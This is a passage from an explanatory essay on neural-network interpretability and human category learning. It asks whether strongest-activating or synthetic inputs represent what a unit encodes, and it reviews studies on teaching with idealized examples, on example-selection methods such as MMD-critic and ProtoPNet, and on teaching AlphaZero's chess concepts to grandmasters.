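Researchers can fix some of this by comparing images of equal contrast, or by looking at the values before the SAE cuts them off at zero. A defender could also argue that the network has no concept apart from its activations. Later layers receive only a number from the unit, so on this view a higher number means more of whatever the unit represents.

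That reply makes the premise true by definition, but the premise then gives no reason to think that activation follows the human concept in the label. Later layers may also not respond to differences at the top of the scale. If they respond the same way to every activation above 3, an input at 9.7 has no more effect on the model's output than one at 4.

### The highest degree and the best example

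Even if activation measures membership, the best example depends on the purpose or the comparison. Celery is a better example than a sandwich if the purpose is to show what dieters should aim to eat, but a worse one if it is to show what they usually eat. People asked for a good example of a bird tend to choose a robin, which resembles many other birds, over the bird that looks least like a mammal.

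One could reply that these criteria usually agree. Rosch and Mervis argued in 1975 that in natural categories of concrete objects, the members most similar to the rest of their category should also be the least similar to members of competing categories. If so, the bird that differs most from other animals would also be near the center of the bird category.

But they were describing categories that people use for objects in the world, and a unit's concept need not have that structure. Davis and Love's rectangles didn't have it, because their rivals lay on one side, which put the members least like the rivals at the edge of the category. If a classifier's units learn in a similar way, the inputs that activate them most strongly will tend to be caricatures. This is an inference from a small model of human learning, and it applies less directly to SAE features, since an SAE learns to rebuild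 a layer's activity rather than to tell labeled categories apart.

A caricature can still be a good example for someone who knows which category it is being contrasted with. Suppose a unit helps a classifier tell huskies from wolves, and its top example is a husky with strikingly blue eyes. Someone who compares that picture with wolves may notice the eyes, but someone who compares it with cats will probably conclude that the unit responds to dogs.

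### The gray square

The third premise can fail even when it is clear which input is best. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that a picture made for a neuron encourages people to assume that it represents the neuron's behavior. They retell the researcher Ferenc Huszár's example of a neuron that detects Gaussian noise, which looks like the static on an old television. A program that searches for this neuron's optimal input may produce a plain gray square.

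To see how, take an image of 224 by 224 pixels with three color values each, which makes 150,528 values. In Gaussian noise, each value comes independently from a bell curve. Let the curve have its center at zero, which stands for mid-gray, and a variance of 1. The distance of an image from plain gray is

*r* = √(*x*₁² + *x*₂² + … ),

and the probability density at that image is proportional to exp(−*r*²/2). Density is the probability per unit of space around a point. It is highest at *r* = 0, where every value is zero and the image is plain gray. If the neuron's activation rises with this density, the gray square is its best input.

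Real samples of noise are far from it. Each squared value averages 1, so *r*² averages 150,528 and *r* is about 388. The random differences between pixels mostly cancel out, so nearly every sample lies within 3 units of that distance. *Neural Empirical Bayes* (2019) gives the general result that Gaussian noise in many dimensions is spread almost evenly over the surface of a sphere whose radius is the standard deviation times the square root of the number of dimensions.

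*The Typical Set of a High-Dimensional Gaussian Distribution* explains why the densest point is so empty. Density falls with distance from the center, but the amount of space at each distance grows faster. Here the space at distance *r* grows as *r* to the power 150,527. Moving from a distance of 1 to a distance of 2 makes each image about 4.5 times less probable, but multiplies the space available by 2 to the power 150,527. The probability of finding a sample at distance *r* is proportional to

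*r*^150,527 × exp(−*r*²/2),

which is greatest when *r*² = 150,527. Beyond that point, the fall in density outweighs the growth in space.

Ordinary experience with bell curves is misleading here, because it comes from one or two dimensions:

| Number of values | Samples within 1 unit of the peak | Typical distance from the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 1 |
| 2 | 39% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 20% | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.02% | 3.2 |
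| 150,528 | Practically none | 388 |

A single value often falls near the peak, but a sample of 150,528 values is near the peak only if almost all of them are close to zero at once, which is very unlikely. Coin tosses work the same way. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, which is about 10^70 times as probable as any particular sequence with 600 heads. But so many sequences have about 600 heads that anyone who tosses the coin 1,000 times will almost certainly get one of those rather than all heads.

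The average of many noise images is also close to plain gray, so the central member and the synthetic image both look like an input the detector never receives. But the top example among a million noise images, the one closest to gray, would still be more than 384 units from gray, and to a person it would look like any other static. A collection of real images would mislead here only if it included gray squares.

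The example shows what can happen, but not how often. A neuron could instead detect noise by responding most when *r* is close to 388, and the gray square would then score badly. Training might produce such a neuron if the network had to tell noise from plain gray. If the training data included no plain gray images, nothing in training would penalize a strong response to one. Photographs are far more regular than noise, so the distance of 388 doesn't apply to them, but the reason for the gap does. Fur, leaves and crowds can vary in many small ways that hardly affect what they are, and an image that maximizes a unit's response may have none of that variation.

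### The best input for a linear unit

A linear unit is simple enough to solve exactly. It multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results:

*a*(*x*) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + …

If |*w*| and |*x*| are the lengths of the lists of weights and values, and *θ* is the angle between them, then

*a*(*x*) = |*w*| × |*x*| × cos *θ*.

Without a limit on size, there is no best input, because doubling *x* doubles any positive activation. If the size is fixed at *R*, only the angle can change. The activation is greatest when cos *θ* = 1, which means that *x* points in the same direction as *w*. The best input is therefore

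*x* = *R* × *w* / |*w*|,

a picture of the unit's own weights, scaled to the permitted size.

This picture fully specifies the direction the unit measures, so a reader can use it to calculate, up to a constant factor, how much any change to the input will raise or lower the activation. But the derivation doesn't use the data, so the picture would be the same whether the unit received photographs, X-rays or noise, even though the inputs that activate it in practice would be very different.

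A two-pixel camera illustrates the difference. The first pixel receives light from a lamp plus daylight, and the second receives only daylight. A unit with weights 1 and −1 subtracts the daylight, so its activation is exactly the lamp's brightness. With the lamp on, the pixels might read 1 and 0 at night, or 6 and 5 at noon, and the activation is 1 both times. Among inputs of a fixed size, the one that activates the unit most has a positive first value and an equally large negative second value, which no camera can record because brightness can't be negative. This input is a caricature of "lamp on" that exaggerates how it differs from daylight alone, and it looks nothing like the camera's reading of a lit lamp at noon.

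In many dimensions, a synthetic image can score far higher than the best real one. For example, a linear unit whose weights have total length 1 typically has an activation between −1 and 1 on the noise images from the previous example, and the best of a million such images would reach about 5. An image of the unit's weights, scaled to the same length as the noise images, scores 388. The top real example would look like static, with no visible trace of the weights. In this case, the synthetic image shows what the unit measures much more clearly, but is much less representative of the inputs the unit receives.

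Units deep inside a network aren't linear, but many respond almost linearly to small changes in a given image. The small change that most increases a unit's activation then shows the unit's local weights. Those weights can vary with the starting image, so one synthetic image can't show them all.

The third premise is most likely to hold for concepts that can vary in only a few ways. If a feature responds to a single word regardless of context, its strongest input contains the same word as its weaker ones. The premise is least likely to hold for a unit such as the cat-and-car neuron in Inception V1, whose strongest input may show only a cat or only a car. People who favor synthetic images can drop the claim that these images are prototypes and still value them for isolating what causes a unit to respond, a claim that Zimmermann and colleagues tested on people.

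## Teaching people a category with idealized examples

An unrepresentative example can still teach a category well. In several experiments, people who studied unusually clear cases later classified ordinary cases better than people who had studied the ordinary cases. In one of them, some of the answers people learned from were false. In 2013, the psychologists Gyslain Giguère and Bradley Love attributed such results to how people consult their memories when they make a decision.

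### Decisions from a few memories

A radiologist looking at an X-ray may recall similar X-rays from other patients and judge it by how those cases turned out. Giguère and Love argued that people recall only a few such cases for each decision, partly at random. If similar cases have had different outcomes, the few recalled can lead to the wrong judgment. Bownds (2013), in *Training our ability to make decisions on uncertain outcomes*, reproduces their picture of such a mistake. A new item lies on the A side of the best dividing line, but the three stored items the person happens to recall favor B, so the person answers B.

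An example shows how much harm this can do. Suppose the stronger of two baseball teams wins 70% of the games between them. A fan recalls some of those games and picks the team that won most of them.

| Games the fan recalls | Picks the stronger team | Predicts the winner correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 58% |
| 3 | 78% | 61% |
| 11 | 92% | 67% |
| All of them | 100% | 70% |

Always picking the stronger team is the best anyone can do, and it is right 70% of the time. A fan who predicts from three remembered games does 9 percentage points worse. Watching another thousand games won't help, because about 30% of those will be upsets too.

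But if someone rewrites the record so that the stronger team always wins, a fan who recalls a single game will pick the stronger team as reliably as one who recalls them all. Giguère and Love called this idealizing the training set. They predicted that it would help people but not a computer program that weighs every stored case, and their results agreed. However, a fan who learns from the rewritten record will overestimate how often the stronger team wins.

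### Baseball games and mammograms

Giguère and Love ran three studies, which they had outlined earlier in a conference abstract, *Determinants of learning difficulty and boundary uncertainty in unidimensional category learning* (2011). Two used artificial perceptual categories, which they idealized by changing how much the items varied and what feedback people received. The third used real baseball games. In all three, people who had trained on idealized items did better on a test with actual ones.

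Medical Xpress' *'Clean' your memory to pick a winner, study says* (2013) describes the baseball study in more detail. Participants predicted the winners of Major League games and then learned whether they were right. One group heard the true results. For the other group, the researchers ranked the teams by wins and changed the results so that the higher-ranked team always won. Both groups then predicted the league's remaining games without feedback. The group that had heard false results predicted significantly better, and came close to a computer model optimized for prediction.

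Idealized examples can help even without false feedback. In *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, Hornsby and Love (2014) changed only which images people studied. One group learned to tell normal mammograms from tumorous ones using only images that a preliminary study had shown to be relatively unambiguous. The other group studied a representative range. The first group was more accurate on a test that included images of all kinds.

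Like top examples, these mammograms are real images selected for clarity. However, the preliminary study measured how clear they were to people, not how strongly a network responded to them. These can differ, as when a unit responds most to a texture that people barely notice. Studying only unambiguous images also has a weakness. Stored cases can't guide a decision about an image that resembles none of them, and Hornsby and Love found that people who had studied only unambiguous images had difficulty with test images that were very dissimilar to those.

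### Where an optimizer puts twenty training items

In these studies, the experimenters used their own judgment to decide what made a training set ideal. Patil, Zhu and colleagues (2014), in *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners*, instead gave a program a model of the learner and a description of the test, and the program searched for the 20 training items that would give the learner the lowest expected error.

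The learner is the exemplar model with the exponent γ, which controls how decisive the answers are. Patil and colleagues interpret γ as a limit on retrieval. In their interpretation, a person judging a new item retrieves stored items one at a time, and the items most similar to the new one are the most likely to be retrieved. Each retrieved item moves a tally one step toward its own category, A or B, and the person answers when the tally is γ steps from zero. When γ is low, a few chance retrievals can decide the answer, but a higher γ requires more retrievals, which reduces the effect of chance. The model also adds a constant to each category's total similarity to represent irrelevant memories.

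Patil and colleagues fitted this model to people's answers in one of Giguère and Love's perceptual experiments, which gave a γ of about 4.8. To represent a learner with nearly unlimited retrieval, they raised γ to 48 and kept everything else the same.

The items are lines whose lengths run from 0 to 1. Lines longer than 0.5 mostly belong to one category and shorter lines mostly to the other, with exceptions by chance. If *p*(*z*) is the true probability that a line of length *z* belongs to the long category, and *P*(*z*) is the probability that the learner puts it there, the expected error on that line is

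*p*(*z*) × (1 − *P*(*z*)) + (1 − *p*(*z*)) × *P*(*z*).

The program averages this over 60 evenly spaced test lengths and adjusts the 20 training lines to make the average as small as possible. It labels each training line by which side of the boundary it falls on, so the training answers contain no exceptions. The test does contain exceptions, so even a perfect classifier would have an error of 0.216.

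For the learner with limited retrieval, the best set was two clumps, one for each category, both far from the boundary. For the other learner, many sets were equally good, so Patil and colleagues picked two. One was a pair of clumps close to the boundary, and the other was spread evenly outward from it. They compared these with random sets, which kept the chance exceptions.

| Training set | Predicted error, limited retrieval | Predicted error, nearly unlimited retrieval |
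|---|---|---|
| Clumps far from the boundary | 0.245 | 0.216 |
| Spread evenly | 0.261 | 0.216 |
| Clumps near the boundary | 0.397 | 0.216 |
| Random | 0.332 | 0.262 |

The near clumps are bad for the limited learner because they are so close together that every line resembles both. For a test line of length 0.75, with ten training lines at 0.435 and ten at 0.565, the long category's total similarity is only about 1.5 times the short category's, and the constant for irrelevant memories lowers that ratio to 1.2. With a γ of 4.8, the model then calls the line long 71% of the time. If the clumps were at 0.2 and 0.8, the ratio would be 1.9, and the model would call the line long 96% of the time. With a γ of 48, the model is nearly certain even at a ratio of 1.2, so the distance between the clumps hardly matters.

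Patil and colleagues then trained 600 people online, each on one of the four kinds of set. The lines appeared one at a time in random places on the screen, 20 with feedback and then 60 without. People who had trained on the far clumps or the even spread did best, with no significant difference between them. Those who had trained next to the boundary did worst, significantly worse than people with random sets, who got some misleading feedback. Consistent feedback therefore didn't make up for lines that were hard to keep apart in memory.

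People's scores matched the predictions for limited retrieval much more closely than those for nearly unlimited retrieval. In the groups that did best, people also changed their answers less often between lines of neighboring lengths, as expected if their decisions were less noisy. Poor eyesight can't explain the result, since 97% of participants could tell which of the two near-boundary lengths was longer. But they made that comparison with both lines side by side, and in training they had to remember lengths from one trial to the next, so imprecise memories of length might have caused some of the errors that Patil and colleagues attribute to random retrieval. Either way, training items on opposite sides of the boundary work better when people can't mix them up.

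The difference between the two model learners also matters for automated tests of explanations. A language model that judges an explanation has all the examples in its input at once. If it uses them all effectively, it may do equally well with sets of examples that differ greatly in how well they teach people.

### Exaggeration helps people find what matters

In computational theories of learning, the best training examples are often those close to the category boundary, because they show most precisely where it is. This is the opposite of what worked for Patil's participants. A perfect learner who knows that only length matters needs just two lines, one on either side of the boundary. Pashler and Mozer (2013), in *When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?*, looked for the conditions under which people learn better from clearer examples. They use "fading" to mean starting with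 an exaggerated difference between two categories and reducing it during training.

They ran seven experiments with students. In each, one group had faded training and the other practiced only on the hard difference used in the final test. In the simplest task, students judged whether a tone was longer or shorter than half a second. The hard tones lasted 470 and 530 milliseconds, and faded training started with tones of 400 and 600. In later experiments, students sorted cartoon "demons" into Old World and New World types. Only the height of the horns mattered, but the demons also varied in eye size, brightness and whether they had a nose. Students who guessed would be right about 50% of the time.

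| Task | Final test after fading | Final test after hard training |
|---|---|---|
| Duration of a tone | 67.8% | 66.1% |
| Length of a line, on a fixed fading schedule | 75.8% | 74.9% |
| Demons' horn height | 69.0% | 49.0% |
| Horn height, with a larger difference | 97.8% | 67.1% |
| Horn height, named halfway through training | 69.5% | 75.1% |
| Demons' color saturation | 60.9% | 51.0% |

Fading made training easier in every case, but it improved the final score only when students had to discover what to look at. In the most informative case, the fifth row, everyone was told in a message halfway through training that horn height was the key feature. The group with hard training, which had learned nothing until then, improved at once, and the advantage of fading disappeared. Fading also helped with color saturation, which is hard to put into words, but students lost part of that gain during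 the test.

Pashler and Mozer describe an analysis by Khan, Zhu and Mutlu that shows why a good teacher might start far from the boundary. In an invented version, horn height and eye size both run from 0 to 10. A learner sees an Old World demon with horns of 1 and a New World demon with horns of 9, so a dividing line anywhere between 1 and 9 would fit. The same demons happen to have eyes of 4 and 6, so a rule about eyes would have to draw its line between 4 and 6. Because more of the possible horn rules fit, horns seem more likely to be what matters. Horns of 4.9 and 5.1 would locate the dividing line almost exactly, but only for someone who already knew that horns mattered. So the teacher should begin with distant examples and move toward the boundary once the learner has found the right dimension.

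Pashler and Mozer think it more likely that people keep an error-prone estimate of how well each dimension goes with the category, and that an exaggerated difference stands out despite the errors. Neither explanation accounts for the poor scores of Patil's near-boundary group, who had only length to attend to, but differences in practice and testing could. Pashler and Mozer's students practiced for 480 trials and took a test on exactly the tones or lines that the hard group had practiced, while Patil's participants had 20 trials and a test over the whole range of lengths.

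A person looking at images that activate a unit faces the same problem as the students with the demons. The photographs differ in many ways, and the unit could be responding to any of them. Exaggerated examples should help the person find the difference that matters. A correct label should also help, and may make the exaggeration unnecessary. A wrong label could make the task harder, since "apology" directs attention to remorse when the feature may be responding to politeness.

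### Easier photographs and altered ones

Stretching a horn is simple, but nobody has a similarly simple way to adjust the differences between two species of moth. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2024), in *L-WISE*, used a neural network to find one. Their network had learned to classify images despite small, deliberately misleading changes to the pixels. This training makes a network's responses more like human perception. The score the network gives an image's correct category predicts how often people recognize the image.

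The method selects photographs with high values of this score, because people find them easier, and adjusts pixels to raise the score further. The adjustment works like synthesizing an image, except that the program starts from a photograph, can change it only slightly, and tries to raise the output for the correct category instead of the activation of an internal unit. It enlarged the wing spots on one moth, and blurred or nearly erased the buffalo behind an antelope in another picture. When Talbot and colleagues flashed pictures of familiar animals for 17 milliseconds, people identified 75% of the original photographs and up to 84% of the altered ones. Ordinary corrections of contrast and lighting made no significant difference.

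They then taught people unfamiliar categories in 128 training trials, split into eight blocks. In the first block, people saw only the easiest 10% of images, with the strongest alterations. Each later block allowed harder images and halved the strength of the alterations, until the last two, which gave no help. Comparison groups saw random, unaltered photographs throughout training, and the final test used the same kind of photographs for everyone.

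People who had the full method beat chance by a wider margin than the comparison group did. The margin was 58% wider for moths, 72% wider for skin lesions and 33% wider for samples of colon tissue. They also finished training 20 to 23% sooner. The accuracy gains were smaller in absolute terms. For skin lesions, where guessing gives 25% accuracy, the average was 47% with the full method and 38% in the comparison group.

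For two of the tasks, Talbot and colleagues also tried each kind of help alone, and with the order of the assisted trials shuffled:

| Training images | Moths, test accuracy | Skin lesions, test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random and unaltered | 47% | 38% |
| Altered, with the alterations fading | 58% | 45% |
| Altered, in shuffled order | 53% | 39% |
| Selected, from easy to hard | 49% | 44% |
| Selected, in shuffled order | 58% | 45% |
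| Selected and altered, both fading | 60% | 47% |

This is close to a direct comparison of real and constructed examples, with both idealized by the same network. On both tasks, people reached the same accuracy with the best version of each. Combining the two gave slightly higher scores, but the improvement over either alone was not statistically significant. With about 30 people in most groups, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Order mattered for the altered images, with people learning much less when the alterations didn't fade. For the selected images, the training set only needed to be easier than average overall.

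Idealization also removed variety. Strongly altered pictures of harmless moles tended to become smooth, uniform blobs. This makes the contrast with melanomas obvious, because melanomas are usually asymmetric with irregular borders, but it hides how much harmless moles differ from one another. Talbot and colleagues see a similar risk in selecting the highest-scoring images, which may all show a narrow part of the category. Their skin images came mostly from people with pale skin, and melanoma often looks different on darker skin. Altering an image to look more like melanoma may therefore exaggerate how the disease looks on pale skin, and a doctor who learned from such images could miss it in patients with darker skin.

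Easier training can also improve performance on hard cases. In *Gist-first Learning Facilitates Category Abstraction Across GAN-generated Scene Space*, Rahman, Newton and Wammes (2026) trained people on computer-generated pictures of rooms that changed gradually from one category to another. The "easy" group saw a third as many of the most difficult scenes as the "hard" group, but classified those scenes better. It was also better on new scenes from outside the range it had studied, though not on new scenes within that range.

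That result seems to conflict with the trouble Hornsby and Love's participants had with unfamiliar mammograms. One difference is that the mammogram group studied only unambiguous images, while the easy group also studied some difficult scenes. A few hard cases among many clear ones may be enough to prevent the problem, but neither study was designed to test this.

### Coherent sets and ready-made prototypes

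A training set can also be idealized by choosing examples near a category's center, without regard to its boundary. In *Training Set Coherence and Set Size Effects on Concept Generalization and Recognition*, Bowman and Zeithamova (2020) varied how many examples people studied and how similar these were to the category's average. People who studied examples closer to the average learned faster and classified new items better. The number of examples had little effect. In later experiments, people who studied examples closer to the average were better at classifying even the new items furthest from the center.

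Coherent sets also changed how people seemed to classify. The closer the examples were to the average, the better a prototype model fitted people's answers. Memory for the individual examples did not differ reliably between the conditions. These results suggest that nine similar images will convey a unit's common theme better than nine varied ones, and that adding more similar images won't help much. This holds only if the concept has a single center. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, nine similar pictures of cats would explain only its response to cats.

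A teacher can show people the center of a category, its prototype, instead of leaving them to work it out. Medin, Altom and Murphy (1984) taught people two loosely defined categories of geometric shapes that varied on four dimensions, each with two possible values. Some people saw only individual members. Others learned the prototype's values before seeing the members, or learned both together. The later choices of people who were given the prototype fitted a mixture of similarity to it and similarity to the members they remembered. People who had seen only members seemed to rely on remembered members alone, although they could accurately state the prototype's values when asked.

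People can know what a typical member of a category looks like without using that knowledge to classify. If this also holds for explanations of units, showing a summary, such as an average image or a description, next to real examples will influence people's predictions even when they could have worked out the summary from the examples. This helps if the summary is accurate. If the summary leaves something out, the real examples can only partly correct it, because people still give the summary some weight.

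### When the boundary is unknown

The researchers who ran these experiments knew the right answers. They had chosen the length that divided the lines and the height that divided the demons, and they had a diagnosis for each image and a league table. Most of the categories also differed on only one or a few dimensions. The photographs in L-WISE were much richer, but people sorted them into only two or four predefined categories.

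Anyone who idealizes a training set uses that knowledge to decide which cases would mislead a learner. In baseball, an upset is largely chance, so removing it takes out noise. An odd response from a network is usually not chance, because a trained network normally produces the same activation when given the same input. In the invented "apology" example, the notice about the cancelled train would score 0.9 every time. A researcher who dropped it as an unclear apology, or who kept only the strongest activations, would remove evidence about what the feature responds to. Someone who learned from either set would probably give more consistent answers than someone who had seen the full range, including consistently wrong answers about trains.

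Idealization also couldn't have lowered scores in these experiments by hiding a second cluster, because the tests measured how well people found a boundary that the training set had made clearer. In the earlier category with members at 1, 1 and 9, someone idealizing the set would probably drop the 9 as an outlier, leaving examples that are easy to learn.

Fading is a possible compromise. A display could begin with clear examples, so that people learn which property to look at, and then move down the activation scale, ending with a random sample of everything that activates the feature. Nobody would have to decide in advance which weak cases belong. People might still be slow to learn from the cases that don't fit, as Smith and Minda's students were with exceptions.

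## Choosing a few real examples to represent a category

People can look at only a few examples of what activates a feature. Nine random examples may miss a rare use of the feature, and the nine that activate it most strongly may all show the same use. A program can instead search the real inputs for a few that together represent the rest. Patil and colleagues' program chose training items by predicting a learner's errors, which required knowing the right answers. Other programs need only a measure of how similar two inputs are.

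### Prototypes and criticisms

*Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) describes a method called MMD-critic. It first picks prototypes, which here are real items that as a group resemble the whole dataset as closely as possible. It then picks "criticisms", real items that the prototypes represent badly. Kim and colleagues added the criticisms because people tend to overgeneralize from typical cases.

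The method needs a similarity *k*(*x*, *y*) that is 1 for identical items and falls toward 0 as they become more different. If the data are *x*₁, …, *x*ₙ and the prototypes are *p*₁, …, *p*ₘ, the program tries to minimize the squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = (1/*n*²) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *x*ⱼ) − (2/*nm*) Σ *k*(*x*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ) + (1/*m*²) Σ *k*(*p*ᵢ, *p*ⱼ)

The first term is the average similarity between data items, which the program can't change. The second term rewards prototypes that resemble the data, and the third penalizes prototypes that resemble each other. The program adds one prototype at a time, always taking the item that lowers the total most.

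To find criticisms, the program calculates for each item

*f*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *k*(*x*, *x*ᵢ) − (1/*m*) Σ *k*(*x*, *p*ⱼ),

which is the item's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. A large positive value means that the prototypes underrepresent items like *x*, and a large negative value means that they overrepresent them. The criticisms are the items with the largest values of either sign, and an extra term favors criticisms that differ from one another.

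Suppose ten passages activate the invented "apology" feature: six polite notices about delays, three apologies and one message of condolence. For simplicity, let similarity be 1 between passages of the same kind and 0 otherwise. The first prototype is a notice, which gives an MMD² of 0.26. Adding an apology lowers it to 0.06, and adding a second notice lowers it to 0.016. One passage of each kind would give 0.127, because condolences would make up a third of the prototypes but only a tenth of the data. With two notices and an apology as prototypes, *f* is −0.07 for notices, −0.03 for apologies and 0.1 for the condolence, so the condolence becomes the first criticism.

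A person who saw these four passages would have good reason to doubt the label "apology". But the result depends on the similarity measure. If the measure scored notices and apologies as nearly the same because both contain "sorry", the program would group them into one large cluster and might never show an apology. For photographs, Kim and colleagues measured similarity using a neural network's internal representation of each image, and they list the effect of this choice as a question for future work. A criticism is only an unusual item, so it could be a rare use of the feature or a corrupted file.

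Kim and colleagues tested the method in a pilot study. Participants assigned new images to groups, working from all the images in each group, prototypes alone, prototypes with criticisms, or a small random selection. They did best with prototypes and criticisms, according to a review that NIPS (2016) published alongside the paper. One participant said this display caused less confusion than searching for patterns in a huge number of images. However, the study had only three participants, who answered 21 questions each. If the questions were divided equally, each display got about 16 answers, so a measured accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of 10 percentage points. That is too imprecise to show how much the criticisms added to the prototypes.

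### How people choose examples for teaching

MMD-critic reproduces the proportions of the data, but a teacher may care more about including every kind of case. One formula for this is the coverage of a set *S* of chosen examples,

coverage(*S*) = Σ max *k*(*x*ᵢ, *s*),

where the maximum is over the examples *s* in *S*. Each item counts only its similarity to the closest example, so a second notice adds nothing once the set has one. If the three apologies activate the feature most strongly, four reasonable rules choose four different sets of three passages:

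| Rule | Passages chosen |
|---|---|
| Strongest activation | Three apologies |
| Highest average similarity to all ten passages | Three notices |
| Lowest MMD² | Two notices and an apology |
| Best coverage | One of each kind |

Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette (2026), in *What Makes a Good Example?*, asked which rules resemble the way people choose examples for teaching. They told 24 adults to imagine being astrobiologists training newcomers to recognize alien species. Within each of the three species, color, shape and size changed gradually from one creature to a very different one. Participants saw members of a species and picked one, two or three to teach with.

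When people could pick only one alien, the most popular choice was the one in the middle of the range, but it made up only 26% of choices. Each end of the range got 12.5%. On average, the chosen alien was not reliably closer to the middle than a random one would have been. With two picks, the most popular choice was both ends, and with three it was both ends and the middle. The chosen sets of three spanned about 91% of the range, compared with 57% for random sets.

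Qiu and colleagues then applied several rules to two image networks' representations of the same pictures, and compared the rules' choices with people's. Coverage matched people most closely on how far apart the chosen aliens were, with both networks. A mixture of coverage and diversity, applied to one of the networks, matched most closely on how far the aliens were from the middle. Diversity is a rule that favors examples far apart from one another. Diversity alone matched people's choices less well, as did choosing the aliens with the highest average similarity to the rest.

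These results show only which examples teachers choose, since nobody then tried to learn from them. The ends of a range are good teaching examples only if the learner assumes that everything between them also belongs to the category. That assumption was correct for the aliens but would be wrong for the cat-and-car neuron in Inception V1. The ends of a category's range also differ from the ends of an activation scale, because the aliens at both ends are full members of their species.

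### Why the highest-ranked examples may not be the best set

Developers face a similar choice when they explain a language model's output by showing the training documents that contributed to it. Programs can estimate each document's influence on the output. In *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, Schoenegger and Roth (2026) point out two problems with the obvious approach of showing the few documents with the highest scores. These documents are often outliers that influence many different outputs, so they reveal little about the one being explained, and they may repeat one another.

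Schoenegger and Roth score a set of documents using gradients. A text's gradient is a list of numbers describing how the model's error on that text would change if each of the model's internal settings changed slightly. The score measures how well a weighted average of the selected documents' gradients reproduces the output's gradient. It is the squared length of the output's gradient divided by the squared error of the reproduction. A higher score is better, and a score of 1 means the average does no better than a list of zeros.

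Suppose the output's gradient is (1, 1), two documents have the gradient (2, 0), and a third has (0, 1.9). One common way to estimate influence is to multiply the matching numbers and add the results, which gives 2 for each of the first two documents and 1.9 for the third. A program that takes the two highest-ranked documents will choose the identical pair. Any weighted average of that pair is (2, 0), which has a squared error of 2. Dividing this by the squared length of (1, 1), which is also 2, gives a score of 1. If the program replaces one of the pair with the third document, an equal mixture is (1, 0.95), which nearly matches the output's gradient.

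Schoenegger and Roth compared ways of selecting training documents on three small language models, using about 87,000 documents and 1,000 test outputs, with sets of 1, 5, 10 or 25 documents. Common selection methods often scored worse than random selection. Their own method starts with the 100 most influential documents and adds one at a time to the set, balancing each document's influence against how much it adds to the set's coverage. This made better use of a small number of documents than taking the highest-ranked ones.

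They also checked the score by training each model for one step on a selected set and testing whether this raised the probability of the original output more than training on a random set did. The score could predict whether a set supported the output. They did not test whether people understood the outputs better, and how much an example influences one output is different from how strongly it activates a feature. But a feature's top examples can be redundant in the same way, as twenty effusive apologies would be.

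### Real patches as prototypes inside a network

Some networks classify an input by comparing it with real examples, and those examples then help explain the decision. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), Chaofan Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, the best known of these networks. It might classify a bird as a cardinal because one part of the photograph resembles a cardinal's crest in a training image and another resembles a cardinal's beak.

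Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, explain how it works. An ordinary image network turns a photograph into a grid of vectors (lists of numbers), with one vector for each region. Each category has a fixed number of prototypes, which are vectors of the same length. The network calculates the squared distance *d*² between each region and each prototype, and converts it into a similarity,

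*s* = log[(*d*² + 1) / (*d*² + *ε*)],

where *ε* is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. With *ε* = 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. Only the best-matching region counts for each prototype. The last layer multiplies these best scores by weights and adds them up to get a total for each category.

Training moves the prototypes closer to regions of images from their own category and farther from regions of images from other categories. At that stage a prototype is a list of numbers that may not match any region of a real image. The program then replaces each prototype with the vector of the nearest region in a training image from its category, and adjusts the last layer to work with the new prototypes. Every prototype now corresponds to a region of a real image that people can look at.

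People may still misunderstand why the network matches that patch with a new one. The network compares vectors, and two patches can have similar vectors for reasons that aren't obvious from the pictures. A patch of a red wing could match because of its color, texture or outline. Meike Nauta and colleagues changed properties such as hue, texture and shape and measured how the similarity changed. They found that a prototype's appearance can mislead people about which property matters. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues showed that image compression, and tiny changes designed to fool the network, can disrupt its comparisons, so two patches that look the same to a person may have very different vectors. Other critics have questioned how programs choose which part of the training image to display as the prototype.

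Ma and colleagues have proposed showing several training patches for each prototype, which would help people find the property that matters. If the patches have different outlines but are all red, a person can rule out the outline.

Schlinge and colleagues assembled 22 measures of how interpretable these networks are, 13 of them new, and applied them to ProtoPNet and two later designs, ProtoPool and PIPNet. The datasets included 200 bird species and 196 car models. For one dataset of animals, they gave the training and test images different backgrounds to check whether prototypes focus on the animal or its surroundings. Chen and colleagues had noticed that some of ProtoPNet's prototypes focused on the background and had proposed removing them after training. Schlinge and colleagues consider the networks not yet reliable enough to support people's decisions, citing earlier studies in which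 people struggled to predict the networks' answers from such explanations.

### Teaching grandmasters concepts from AlphaZero

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) tested whether selected examples can teach a concept that, unlike a bird species, has no human name. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, plays better than any human. The researchers looked for concepts in its internal activity and tried to teach them to four of the world's best players.

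They represented a concept as a direction *v* in AlphaZero's internal activity, which makes it a feature in the sense used for language models. AlphaZero chooses a move by exploring possible continuations of the game. For a given position, let *z*ₜ⁺ be the internal activity after *t* moves of the continuation it prefers, and *z*ₜ⁻ the activity after *t* moves of a worse one. The program looks for the *v* with the smallest total size, |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + …, such that

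*v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ for every *t*.

The concept must therefore be at least as present throughout the preferred plan as in the rejected one. The inequality is reversed for plans that avoid something. Keeping *v* small makes most of its entries zero, which removes irrelevant information. To find concepts that take a long time to learn, Schut and colleagues started from positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one slightly stronger, disagreed about the best move.

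Most of the candidates were either familiar or useful only in a single position, so they filtered them in two steps:

1. **Can another program learn it?** They collected further positions that satisfied the concept's inequalities and trained an early version of AlphaZero on some of them. They then tested whether it chose the final version's moves on the others. The early version had to start out agreeing with the final one on less than 20% of the positions. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
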